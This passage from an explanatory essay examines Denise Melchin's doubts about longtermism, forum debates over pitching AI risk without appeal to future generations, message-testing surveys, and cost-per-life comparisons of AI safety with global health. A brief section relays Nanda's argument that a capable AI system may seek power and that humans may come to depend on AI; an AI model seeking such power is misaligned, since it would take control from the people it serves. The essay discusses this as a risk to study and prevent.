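# Denise Melchin's doubts about longtermism and whether AI risk work needs it

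## What longtermism claims, and why Denise Melchin doubted it in 2021

Longtermism is the view that we should treat the wellbeing of future generations as one of our main moral priorities today. It developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with their donations and careers. The usual argument is that people matter equally whenever they live, and that if humanity lasts, far more people will live after us than are alive today. Some of what we do now could change how those lives go, or whether anyone gets to live them. Strong longtermism holds that protecting future generations should be the single most important moral priority of our time. Many people accept longtermism but reject the strong version.

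Longtermists often work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk* counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent failure to reach a good state alongside extinction. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the risk that all humans die. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of killing a large share of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forecast of such disasters, sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would exceed that threshold, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

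Advanced AI could cause any of these disasters, and many effective altruists came to worry about it through longtermism. But Denise Melchin (2021), in *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, wrote that causes associated with longtermism could well matter on other grounds. In the post, published on the EA Forum on 23 September 2021, Melchin discusses longtermism as a worldview and takes no position on cause prioritisation, the question of which problems should get money and effort. The title includes "probably" because Melchin had not looked into most of the points thoroughly. The post drew 49 comments, many of them long, and the forum's page *Criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies* lists it as further reading.

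Melchin wanted the future to be good, and cared much less whether it was long or big. The post lists the reasons as cruxes, points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion. Under each one, Melchin wrote what would prompt that change of mind.

### The quality of the future

Much of the enthusiasm for a vast future comes from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, and counts the wellbeing of additional people in full. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Melchin thinks creating happy people is valuable, but much less valuable than preventing misery, so she is not greatly troubled if humanity never spreads to the stars. She still thinks extinction would be terrible, mostly because of its short-term impact.

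One commenter read this as a person-affecting view, on which making people happy matters but making additional happy people does not, or matters far less. Melchin replied to another that creating happy people counts "somewhat". Melchin's view therefore differs from the total view in how much weight it gives to created lives, and that difference alone may not be enough to support Melchin's conclusion. If the future could hold a million times as many people as the present, it would still matter far more even if each created life counted for a hundredth of its full value. The conclusion therefore also depends on Melchin's other doubts.

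Three things would change Melchin's mind here. The first is evidence that people across a wide variety of groups, on reflection, care about a larger future population. Melchin would give extra weight to those who suffer most, and would take it very seriously if they put the long-term future ahead of relieving their own pain. The second is a convincing case that moral realism is right (that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them) and that utilitarianism is the true moral theory. The third is a world in which everybody already lived as well as Melchin does.

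Commenters responded to the first of these with mixed survey evidence. When asked to think about the very long-term consequences, only about half of a British sample and under 40% of an American one judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. More did so when the researchers told them to assume a utopian future, but Melchin's doubts include whether to expect one.

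Another commenter objected that the case for longtermism does not need the total view, since the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that many moral theories imply longtermism. Melchin had already conceded in the post that you can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, but claimed that people who depart from total utilitarianism will probably not go "all the way".

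Melchin's second doubt about quality is that she does not find humanity "super awesome". People commit genocide, let millions die of hunger and keep billions of animals in factory farms. Few who hear about highly effective charities give away much of their income. Longtermists tend to answer that humanity has not got round to fixing these things yet, and that people are lazy rather than evil. Melchin does not accept laziness as an excuse, because she wants people to *be* good as well as to live well. Large effects from information campaigns would be persuasive evidence against this doubt, because they would suggest that people behave badly out of ignorance.

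Surprisingly, Melchin inferred from this that the wellbeing of future people deserves equal concern only if they are as morally deserving as people today. This seems to me the weakest step in the post. The condition counts against future people only if they are less deserving than we are, and Melchin gives little reason to expect that beyond a worry that hedonism and individualism have gone about as far as they should.

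That worry is part of Melchin's third doubt, about whether the future will be better than the present. Melchin accepted that extreme poverty and slavery had declined and that people were living longer, and expected these trends to continue. But Melchin thought most of this progress fell under care and harm, one of several "foundations" into which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt sorts moral concerns. Someone who cares about loyalty or sanctity may see no progress, and someone who gives great weight to farmed animals may see decline. Melchin wanted to learn more about how people's worldviews affect whether they think the world is improving.

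Several commenters pointed out that even if all of this pessimism is right, it doesn't count against longtermism as such. If the future might be very bad, steering it matters more, and a pessimist has good reason to work on changing humanity's values or on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People whose ethics centre on suffering can be longtermists without expecting the future to be good. One commenter responded to Melchin's remark about totalitarianism by arguing that if only a totalitarian world could be stable for very long, fighting totalitarianism is especially urgent. I think this objection succeeds. Melchin's doubts about the future's quality are reasons not to care much about making the future bigger, but they don't justify ignoring a long future that somebody could make less bad. To justify that, Melchin needs the next two cruxes.

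### The length of the future

A very long future requires existential security, a lasting state in which existential risk per century has fallen close to zero. Melchin did not see how humanity could reach that state. People who work on existential risk had spent years convincing Melchin that the risks were large. Melchin then felt "a sense of whiplash" at a view that assumes humanity will overcome them.

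Some longtermists appeal to the Lindy rule, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Self-propagating systems have existed for billions of years, which suggests they will probably last much longer. Melchin replied that the rule should be applied to morally worthwhile human civilisation, which has existed only briefly.

This reflects Melchin's reluctance to act mainly on a rough expected-value calculation that multiplies an uncertain small probability by a huge payoff. Melchin prefers to weigh many considerations together, because the value predicted by Melchin's own back-of-the-envelope calculations had not materialised. Melchin also mentions Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the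 higher expected value, however little you believe the stranger. Arguments that rely on a small chance of a gigantic civilisation can look uncomfortably similar.

Melchin wrote that a solid argument for how humanity could reach existential security would help, and one commenter tried to supply it. The commenter argued that a planet faces some dangers, such as asteroids, for as long as it exists, while AI and engineered pandemics are more like hurdles that a civilisation has to clear once. On this view, making advanced AI safe would mean keeping many AI systems stable through what amounts to millions of years of strategic interaction, and a civilisation able to do that would have solved its other coordination problems too. Settling beyond Earth would remove the dangers tied to one planet. The commenter put the chance of an extremely long future, if humanity survives the present dangers, at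 well over 10%, far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

In a general comment replying to the thread, Melchin said that the line about totalitarianism had not been central, and that even a totalitarian world would be secure only if it stayed locked in permanently. Melchin wondered how much of the belief in existential security comes from people starting out more optimistic about humanity than Melchin is. Melchin took the high risk of extinction seriously but considered it "an argument against longtermism, not in favour of it", because a species that keeps running such risks will not have many descendants.

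Is that right? A simple model helps. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, for ever. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, built on work by the philosopher Toby Ord to show that the expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

*V* is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%. Melchin is clearly right that high risk makes the expected future smaller.

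Priorities, though, depend on how much we gain by lowering the risk. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, every century from this one on becomes more likely in the same proportion, and *V* rises by *V* × *fr*/(1 − *r*). When we substitute the first formula into the second, *r* cancels, leaving a gain of *fv*. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would therefore be worth one century, however dangerous the world is, because the next century brings the same danger back. That is a great deal, but not the astronomical value longtermists tend to have in mind.

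Thorstad also considers a case where the risk stays at 20% for a limited number of centuries and then drops permanently. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160*v*. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the figure falls to 3*v*. If it lasts two centuries but later risk is 1% per century, the figure is 1.6*v*. One of Melchin's commenters had objected that a good final state is worth the same whether the chance of missing it is 5% or 99.99%, so high risk and high stakes are compatible. That holds if there is a final state to reach, which there never is under constant risk.

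So Melchin's reply is right about the size of the future but incomplete about what to do. High risk now is compatible with enormous stakes, provided that the risk falls soon and stays low. Thorstad doubts that space settlement or economic growth would reduce it far and fast enough, but leaves open the argument that superintelligent AI would. Readers of that post objected that the case for longtermism doesn't require certainty about safety. If civilisation has an even chance of reaching a robustly safe state, the expected future is still about half as large as it would be if safety were certain. Thorstad replied that each doubt weakens the case by a few orders of magnitude, including doubts about whether safety will ever come, whether the moral theory is right, and whether the future will turn out well.

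Melchin's doubts combine in much the same way. But putting the chance of lasting safety below 1% takes more confidence than Melchin's post justifies. Melchin can still argue that a calculation that combines a guess with a gigantic number should not decide the matter by itself.

### The power to steer it

A long future would matter less to our choices if we could not affect it. Melchin doubted that people can reliably do good that lasts beyond about 100 years, "maybe within a factor of 3" (33 to 300 years). The one exception is what Melchin calls lock-in, which is any state of the world that humanity can never escape, including extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. If people can prevent or shape a lock-in within that period, they can affect everything after it.

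Melchin avoided the term "existential risk" here because its standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also covers failure to reach a transhumanist future, in which technology takes people far beyond present human limits. Melchin does not regard that failure as a disaster and is concerned with lock-ins about as bad as the present world or worse. A future in which everyone just watches Netflix would be disappointing, but better than a world where people routinely starve.

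If no bad lock-in is both near and avoidable, Melchin would stick with "traditional neartermist" work, such as global health. Melchin planned to investigate soon whether such a lock-in exists. Evidence that people have intentionally shaped events more than a few hundred years ahead could also change Melchin's view.

Commenters cited churches and Jewish institutions built to preserve a faith, Chinese dynasties, and the United States constitution as historical examples of long-term influence. The commenter who offered most of these admitted that only a minority of such plans work out. Another, posting as Khorton, thought the harder question was whether anyone controls the direction of the influence. The Bible has had immense effects, not all of them good, and the apostle Paul could not have guessed how people would read his letters even two centuries later. Melchin doubted that people can influence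 the long-term future reliably, and a list of successes that omits the failures cannot show that they can.

The exception for lock-in is harder to defend as a criticism of longtermists, because most of their work aims to prevent lock-in. One commenter made this point and added the use of AI to entrench bad values permanently to Melchin's list. Another asked why Melchin was not interested in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, given that misaligned AI could lock in vast suffering this century. A commenter also argued that ignorance is not a reason to donate to malaria charities either. If a large asteroid were approaching and nobody knew how to deflect it, we would spend heavily on finding out.

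By this point the dispute is largely about facts. Melchin had said that she did not know how likely the various bad lock-ins were, and that finding out might make her a longtermist of sorts, though she would still feel culturally out of place.

### Later comments on existential risk and AI

Melchin returned to the thread, apparently in April 2022, to share a collection of links and warmly welcome writers who argue for work on existential risk on empirical rather than philosophical grounds. Melchin's examples were an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman and Scott Alexander's essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), which recommends talking about the danger to people alive now. Shulman and Elliott Thornley have since argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. Melchin also linked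 a piece by Shulman on how the worst biological risks, once solved, might stay solved, and noted that this would bring existential security closer.

In 2023 Melchin commented directly on AI, in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). Aschenbrenner estimated that about 300 people were working on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, and called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of the moon landing. Melchin thanked Aschenbrenner for the numbers but found no plan in them. If the post convinced most of the forum and half the university-educated professionals in your city, Melchin asked, "What, concretely, should we do now?"

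The other comment is a fifteen-point summary of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. One of his central arguments is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception, so training an AI towards a goal may also fail to make it want that goal. Pope, an alignment researcher, replies that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, whereas human values appear directly in the data used to train AI systems. Melchin, who has no background in machine learning, ended up puzzled about why Yudkowsky treats present systems as evidence that the AI he fears is getting closer, if that AI would be so unlike them.

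## Arguing for AI risk work without appealing to future generations

Melchin welcomed Scott Alexander's essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, which appeared on the EA Forum on 6 April 2022. Effective altruists were then using the word "longtermism" for more and more of their work, including grant funds and MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future*. Alexander found the philosophy interesting but thought the label seldom helped in conversation with outsiders and might put them off.

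Alexander's main example was AI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Based on these forecasts, Alexander wrote that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". The forecasts are now out of date, and Cotra had already moved the 50% date to 2040 by August 2022. Effective altruists often introduced the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today, so a listener who said no might never hear that AI could threaten their own life.

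Alexander recommended a near-term case for reducing AI risk, meaning one that counts only harm to people alive now. He called it an "existential risk" framework, although his pitch is specifically about extinction. He thought it would spare effective altruists the charge of neglecting people who are suffering today and move the argument to the most important question, whether we are likely to die soon.

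The recommendation relies partly on a claim that longtermists and "thoughtful" short-termists, who plan for the next century or so, rarely disagree in practice. Alexander allowed some exceptions, since longtermists might fund tiny increases in economic growth that compound over centuries, or slow improvements in a civilisation's values. He rarely saw them do either, because most expected AI to end or transform civilisation within 100 years.

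Alexander also constructed a case in which short-termists and longtermists would disagree. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is worth 100 million lives, so a short-termist is indifferent. A longtermist also counts the generations who would never be born, and so prefers to remove the risk of war. Alexander thought real choices were rarely this close, partly because of a rough calculation of what $30 million can buy.

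Commenters gave less artificial examples of disagreements between longtermists and short-termists. A longtermist thinks a pandemic that kills 99% of people is far less bad than one that kills everybody, because humanity may recover. If only living people count, the two are almost equally bad, and bunkers or plans for rebuilding civilisation look much less attractive. The commenter who raised this thought it mattered more for pandemics than for AI. Another pointed out that longtermists need existential security, while a short-termist may be content with low risk during their own lifetime.

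### The same argument from Nanda and Yglesias

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had made much the same case on 11 February 2022. In *Post 45*, he urged effective altruists to simplify their pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk". He argued that two claims justify most of what they do: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Both claims already sound strange to newcomers, and each further claim could put more of them off.

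Nanda then tried to justify the 1%. Evolution produced human intelligence even though brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through the birth canal, so engineers could plausibly do better. Gorillas survive largely because humans want them to, and we might end up depending on AI in the same way. Specifying the right goal for an AI system is also hard, and a highly capable system that makes plans and understands how power is useful may have reason to seek it. Nanda did not think this argument was conclusive, but put the risk at perhaps 10–20%.

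When a commenter mentioned Nanda's post, Alexander replied that he had read it but had not registered how similar it was to his own, and apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing him".

In August 2022 the journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar conclusion in *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, an essay in his newsletter Slow Boring. Yglesias imagined someone investigating bed nets who discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. They would have to convince everyone that the parasite was real, but not convert anyone to the worldview that had led them to study bed nets. In the same way, he argued, the controversial claim about AI is the empirical one, and almost anybody who accepted it would want to prevent the disaster.

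The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that people need to care about future generations before they will *prioritise* existential risk. Yglesias answered that prioritising is "a little bit fake". He writes five columns a week and has little new to say about AI, so giving 10% of his subscription revenue to global health takes nothing away from AI safety. This is fair for a columnist, but a foundation dividing up a budget or a person choosing a career does have to give up one thing for another.

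### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied to Alexander in a long comment, agreeing that global catastrophic risk would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He wanted effective altruists to promote both this idea and longtermism and see how each caught on. But he leaned towards promoting longtermism, in its weaker form, because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

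MacAskill mainly argued that a movement should promote its goals rather than the means it currently favours. People who share the goal will change their methods when the world changes or they learn something new, but people who have only accepted the method may not. He gave examples from other movements. Someone who gives up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which can cause more animals to suffer. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s taught their successors to hate a good source of clean energy.

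MacAskill doubted that longtermists and short-termists agree about what to do even now, and called any such agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money arrives or the evidence changes. People who take up AI risk work out of fear for their own lives may notice that aligned AI could also do wonderful things for them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss". If they judge the risk small by comparison, they may become accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. AI progress may also slow for a decade, in which case these recruits would move on to other things and the people who raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

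MacAskill also thought the pitch missed the danger that, even if researchers solved alignment, people could use obedient AI to lock in bad values forever. He believed that much of the future's expected value is lost this way.

Someone who works on AI risk to protect people now alive should move on to malaria if AI turns out to be safe, and should weigh what AI could do for living people against the danger it poses to them. Only a longtermist would see such changes of mind as desertion. But they do show that longtermists and people with this motive are allies only while their goals coincide, which supports MacAskill's point about fragility. Events so far have gone against his worry about slow progress. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems have become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more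 than a decade before forecasters expected.

The objection about lock-in is stronger. A near-term case covers the harm that a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would do to people alive today, but leaves out everyone born into it later. Melchin would count those people, since she thought preventing a bad lock-in was the one way we could reliably affect the distant future.

### People who work on AI risk without being longtermists

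One commenter replied to MacAskill that AI risk should be "a broad tent". Anyone who works on the problem has to accept the arguments about AI at some point, so asking them to accept longtermism first only adds a hurdle. The commenter thought very few people who believe AI may kill everyone would decline to help because they don't care about future generations. More people might stay away because they first heard of AI risk as an abstract problem about 10^30 future lives. If powerful AI is less than 20 years away, slow efforts to improve humanity's values may also not have time to matter.

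Vanessa Kosoy is a good example of someone a broad coalition on AI risk would need to include. She directs AI research at ALTER, an Israeli charity, and works on the mathematical theory of alignment. On the EA Forum, she calls reducing existential risk from AI her life mission and says that she is not a longtermist. She cares far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers. She considers a disaster that killed 99.99% of people comparably bad to extinction, while a longtermist would consider it much less bad.

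ALTER exists to promote longtermist causes, and Kosoy explained in a job advertisement how she fits in. She takes "longtermist" to describe work that is important *even if* you care only about the long-term future, not *only if* you do. Her case shows that a person can devote a career to AI risk while rejecting most of the philosophy that led effective altruists to it, though one example can't establish how many others think this way.

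Claire Zabel wanted to recruit more widely still. She led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that worked on bringing people into longtermist effective altruism. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), drafted in July 2022, she argued that recruiters should talk less about effective altruism and longtermism and more about existential risk and transformative technology. She imagined longtermists waking up with no memory of how they had got here and learning that such risks might be imminent. She doubted that they would choose moral philosophy as the best way to get other people to help. She added that AI progress had become obvious to the public, more credible people were worried about alignment, and COVID-19 had shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly.

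In her post, Zabel acknowledged that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come in through the existential-risk pitch alone, though she said this was less true in 2023 than in 2022. But recruiters had led with effective altruism for most of the previous decade, so most recruits would have come in that way whichever pitch was better. Zabel proposed shifting a medium-sized share of the effort to the existential-risk pitch for a few years to find out which worked better.

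Commenters defended the older approach of explaining effective altruism's principles. Ollie Base suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped doing this and simply told people that good charities are very effective, they might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Jelle Donders argued that someone looking for the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it qualifies, while someone recruited to existential risk has no particular reason to keep looking for the most important problem. Nanda had raised the same problem with his own pitch but decided the tradeoff was worth it.

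### Which argument persuades, and which the speaker believes

The participants often treat these two questions as one, but surveys can help answer only the first, because the second is about honesty. Alexander recognised this when he wrote that philosophers who are moved by longtermism should say so, whatever the effect on public relations. Nanda and Kosoy can honestly make the near-term case because it is the one that moves them. A longtermist who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could mislead people by telling them that AI might kill everyone they know, since that suggests a much greater danger. Zabel saw an honesty problem with the opposite approach, saying it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on something much more specific.

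On persuasion, MacAskill cited message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By his account, educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The three most successful messages were about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the chance that people's children or grandchildren will face a catastrophe, and a good future for people's children. When asked which of about ten risks governments should prepare for, people put AI last. Another commenter, who couldn't find the results on Rethink's website, objected that the first two messages are mainly about risk, so they support Alexander's position at least as well as MacAskill's.

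Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked a set of ideas on a seven-point scale. Some saw only each idea's name, some only a description, and some both. Longtermism scored badly in all three groups, and more people picked it as their least favourite than any other idea. Global catastrophic risk reduction scored fairly well in all three groups.

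In another pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety 6.00 on average, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

This is good evidence against leading with the word "longtermism", but weaker evidence for leading with death. In the remaining pilot, about 1,400 American adults saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of AI work was about making AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less, though the wording made no apparent difference for pandemics and climate change. Rethink warned against relying heavily on any of these results, because other wordings might do better and liking an idea is different from joining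 a movement. MacAskill was right that such things are hard to guess without testing, since prediction markets got four of six chosen results wrong.

A later test was less favourable to Alexander's pitch. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Alexander expected personal danger to be compelling, and it may be, but people seem to find losing a job easier to imagine than everyone dying.

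People may still agree that extinction is a serious problem. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* discusses a poll in which 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, which was the most common reason. Agreeing with a statement doesn't require doing anything about it, so appealing to extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act.

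### The public case in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the near-term case in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard in March 2026, in a 13-minute talk followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Kestin and Soares asked the audience, before and after, how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They matched the answers of 89 people out of about 180. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

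These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before the talk began. Some may also have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the near-term case can change the views of interested newcomers who listen for an hour, but it provides little evidence of how many would go on to work on the problem.

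## Whether AI risk work beats global health when only living people count

Someone who leaves such a talk convinced that AI could kill everyone still has to decide whether to give money to AI safety or to malaria nets. Melchin's default was global health, where the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life. For a donor who counts only people alive now, the matching figure for AI is

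*C* = *S* / (*N* × *d*)

*C* is the cost of saving one living person on average, *S* is the money spent, *N* is the number of people alive, and *d* is the absolute fall in the probability of extinction. Cutting a 10% risk by one percentage point, to 9%, saves ten times as many people as cutting it by a hundredth of itself, to 9.9%.

Alexander did a version of this calculation in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. With about 7 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of apocalypse would save 7,000 lives in expectation, and charities like GiveWell's could save that many for about $30 million. So even a donor with no interest in future generations should fund existential risk work if $30 million buys more than a one-in-a-million reduction. Alexander thought it would probably buy a much larger one.

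Lifland found this less obvious. Alexander's break-even price of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk equals $3 billion for a 0.01% reduction. One proposed fund was already aiming to achieve a 0.01% reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's price is only three times the top of that range, and nobody can estimate these costs to within a factor of three.

### Lifland's estimates from 2022

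In August 2022 Lifland published a rough comparison of causes that counted current lives only. All the figures below date from then.

| Cause | Cost per human life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland started from an older estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years, treated the 1% as a relative reduction, and used Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk this century. That gives $3 billion / (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01), or $375 per expected life saved.

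AI risk work therefore looked twelve times as cost-effective as global health, but Lifland called the two approximately equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100, because the estimates were so flimsy. If GiveWell found after years of study that a health charity was twelve times better than its current favourites, donors should rush to fund it. A twelvefold lead is much less impressive when it depends on a guess about how far funding reduces AI risk. Lifland concluded that making existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people.

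Some of the rows are weaker than others. Lifland got the top one by dividing the proposed fund's target by the number of lives at stake, so it isn't an estimate of results. One commenter pointed out that someone's willingness to pay a price doesn't show that anybody can deliver at that price. The person who proposed the fund thought the figures could still be about right, but said they came largely from an afternoon's thinking.

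The nuclear row contains an inconsistency. For biological risk, Lifland began with a published estimate that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, or about $104,000 per life. The source called this conservative, so Lifland divided the cost by roughly 100. For nuclear war, Lifland assumed money would be equally effective but used $25 billion, a tenth of the original figure. Dividing the original figure by 100, as for biological risk, would lower the cost per life to $125 and make nuclear war a better buy than AI. But Lifland also paired a 40% chance of nuclear war with 5 billion deaths, the expected toll of a full-scale one. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale war this century, which would raise the $125 to $1,000. A donor can't use the table to decide which of these dangers to work on.

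Someone who strictly counts only creatures alive now should give almost no weight to welfare reforms for farmed chickens, because the birds live for between 40 days and two years and the reforms mostly help those that haven't hatched yet. Lifland's figure also depends heavily on how much a chicken matters compared with a human. One commenter who gave chickens a high weight thought campaigns for them were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's charities.

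### Diminishing returns and the passing of time

A commenter who had written about this for 80,000 Hours argued that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would do far more good than later money. Tens of billions would probably follow over the next few decades, so a donation today adds to a much larger total, at which returns might be 10 to 100 times lower. A tenfold drop would raise Lifland's AI figure to $3,750, barely better than global health, and a hundredfold drop to $37,500. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious, because AI safety was so young that it might have had no easy wins to use up. Someone replied that returns were probably roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. If so, a dollar does a tenth as much good once total spending has grown tenfold.

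Another commenter noticed that Lifland had counted all 8 billion people as beneficiaries throughout the century. Most of them will have died of other causes by 2100, and the survivors will have fewer years left to lose. This matters a lot if the danger is spread evenly over the century, but not if it is only years away. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if we prevented a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who were already alive in 2025. The correction for AI may therefore be only about a fifth.

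### Alexander's reply

Alexander wasn't sure what these numbers were for. Ordinary people won't use them to choose between preventing their own death and giving chickens bigger cages. Effective altruists were spending more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined, so they weren't following the near-term figures either. A perfect philosopher would face a dozen other awkward questions, such as what extinction would mean for animals, and Alexander didn't see why the question of future people's value should come before the others.

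He also asked whether a movement that believed the table should put all its money into AI, and whether it had already used up the best opportunities. He based his own view on a simpler intuition, that extinction would be extra bad "even compared to many billions of deaths".

Lifland accepted much of this and agreed that nobody should put everything into AI based on such rough numbers. But Lifland had pointed out in the dispute over honest pitching that Alexander's intuition already gives some weight to what extinction would prevent. Lifland also thought that anyone who counts future people should be willing to fund much less promising projects, since so much more is at stake.

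But counting future people may not settle the matter in favour of AI. Longtermists who give extinction special priority assume that humanity would recover from any smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked this assumption against three standard models of population. It holds if natural resources limit the population, because survivors have more children until they reach the limit again, but not if social norms determine how many children people have.

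It also fails in the Barro–Becker model, in which economic conditions such as wages and wealth affect how many children parents have. Suppose a war kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, earns the same wage and has the same number of children, so the population is permanently half as large. For the same reason, saving lives while adding capital in proportion would permanently increase the population. A later version of the work puts the cost of doing both at about $45,000 per life, including $5,000 for bed nets. Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about such estimates, which assume that the same model will hold far into the future.

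### What a government should spend

A donor looking for the best use of the next dollar anywhere in the world applies a much stricter test than a government, which usually asks only whether a policy is worth more to its citizens than it costs.

Shulman made the argument in a podcast interview. American agencies would pay up to $4 million to save one citizen, which makes the lives of all Americans worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, then reducing that risk by a relative 1% is worth up to $2.2 trillion. Shulman thought the reduction would cost far less, and that the benefits were probably over 1,000 times the costs. Lifland replied that the argument was "cool in its own right", but that effective altruists should compare work on existential risk with the best alternative rather than with what the US government will pay.

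Shulman and Thornley later worked through a fuller version. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% chance that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people this century. If the risk is the same every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research.

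Shulman and Thornley assume that these precautions would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's usual $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

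Most of this money would go on pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so the result for the whole package doesn't show that the AI part is worthwhile. But on Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending for the US government if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. To match global health at $4,500 per life, the same $10 billion would need about a 1 in 2,250 chance. A donor should therefore require a chance nearly 30 times as high as the US government should, even though the donor counts everyone in the world and the government counts only Americans.

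Thornley drew the same distinction in a forum comment, writing that the more optimistic calculation with Shulman implies a cost of about $9,000 per living person saved, and that malaria prevention would save about two people for that money. Someone replied that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would cost only $325 per life even if it took a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion. Shulman and Thornley's optimistic figures imply $800 billion for the same reduction. Thornley conceded that there is little evidence to guide such estimates.

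### Why longtermism has a limited role in policy

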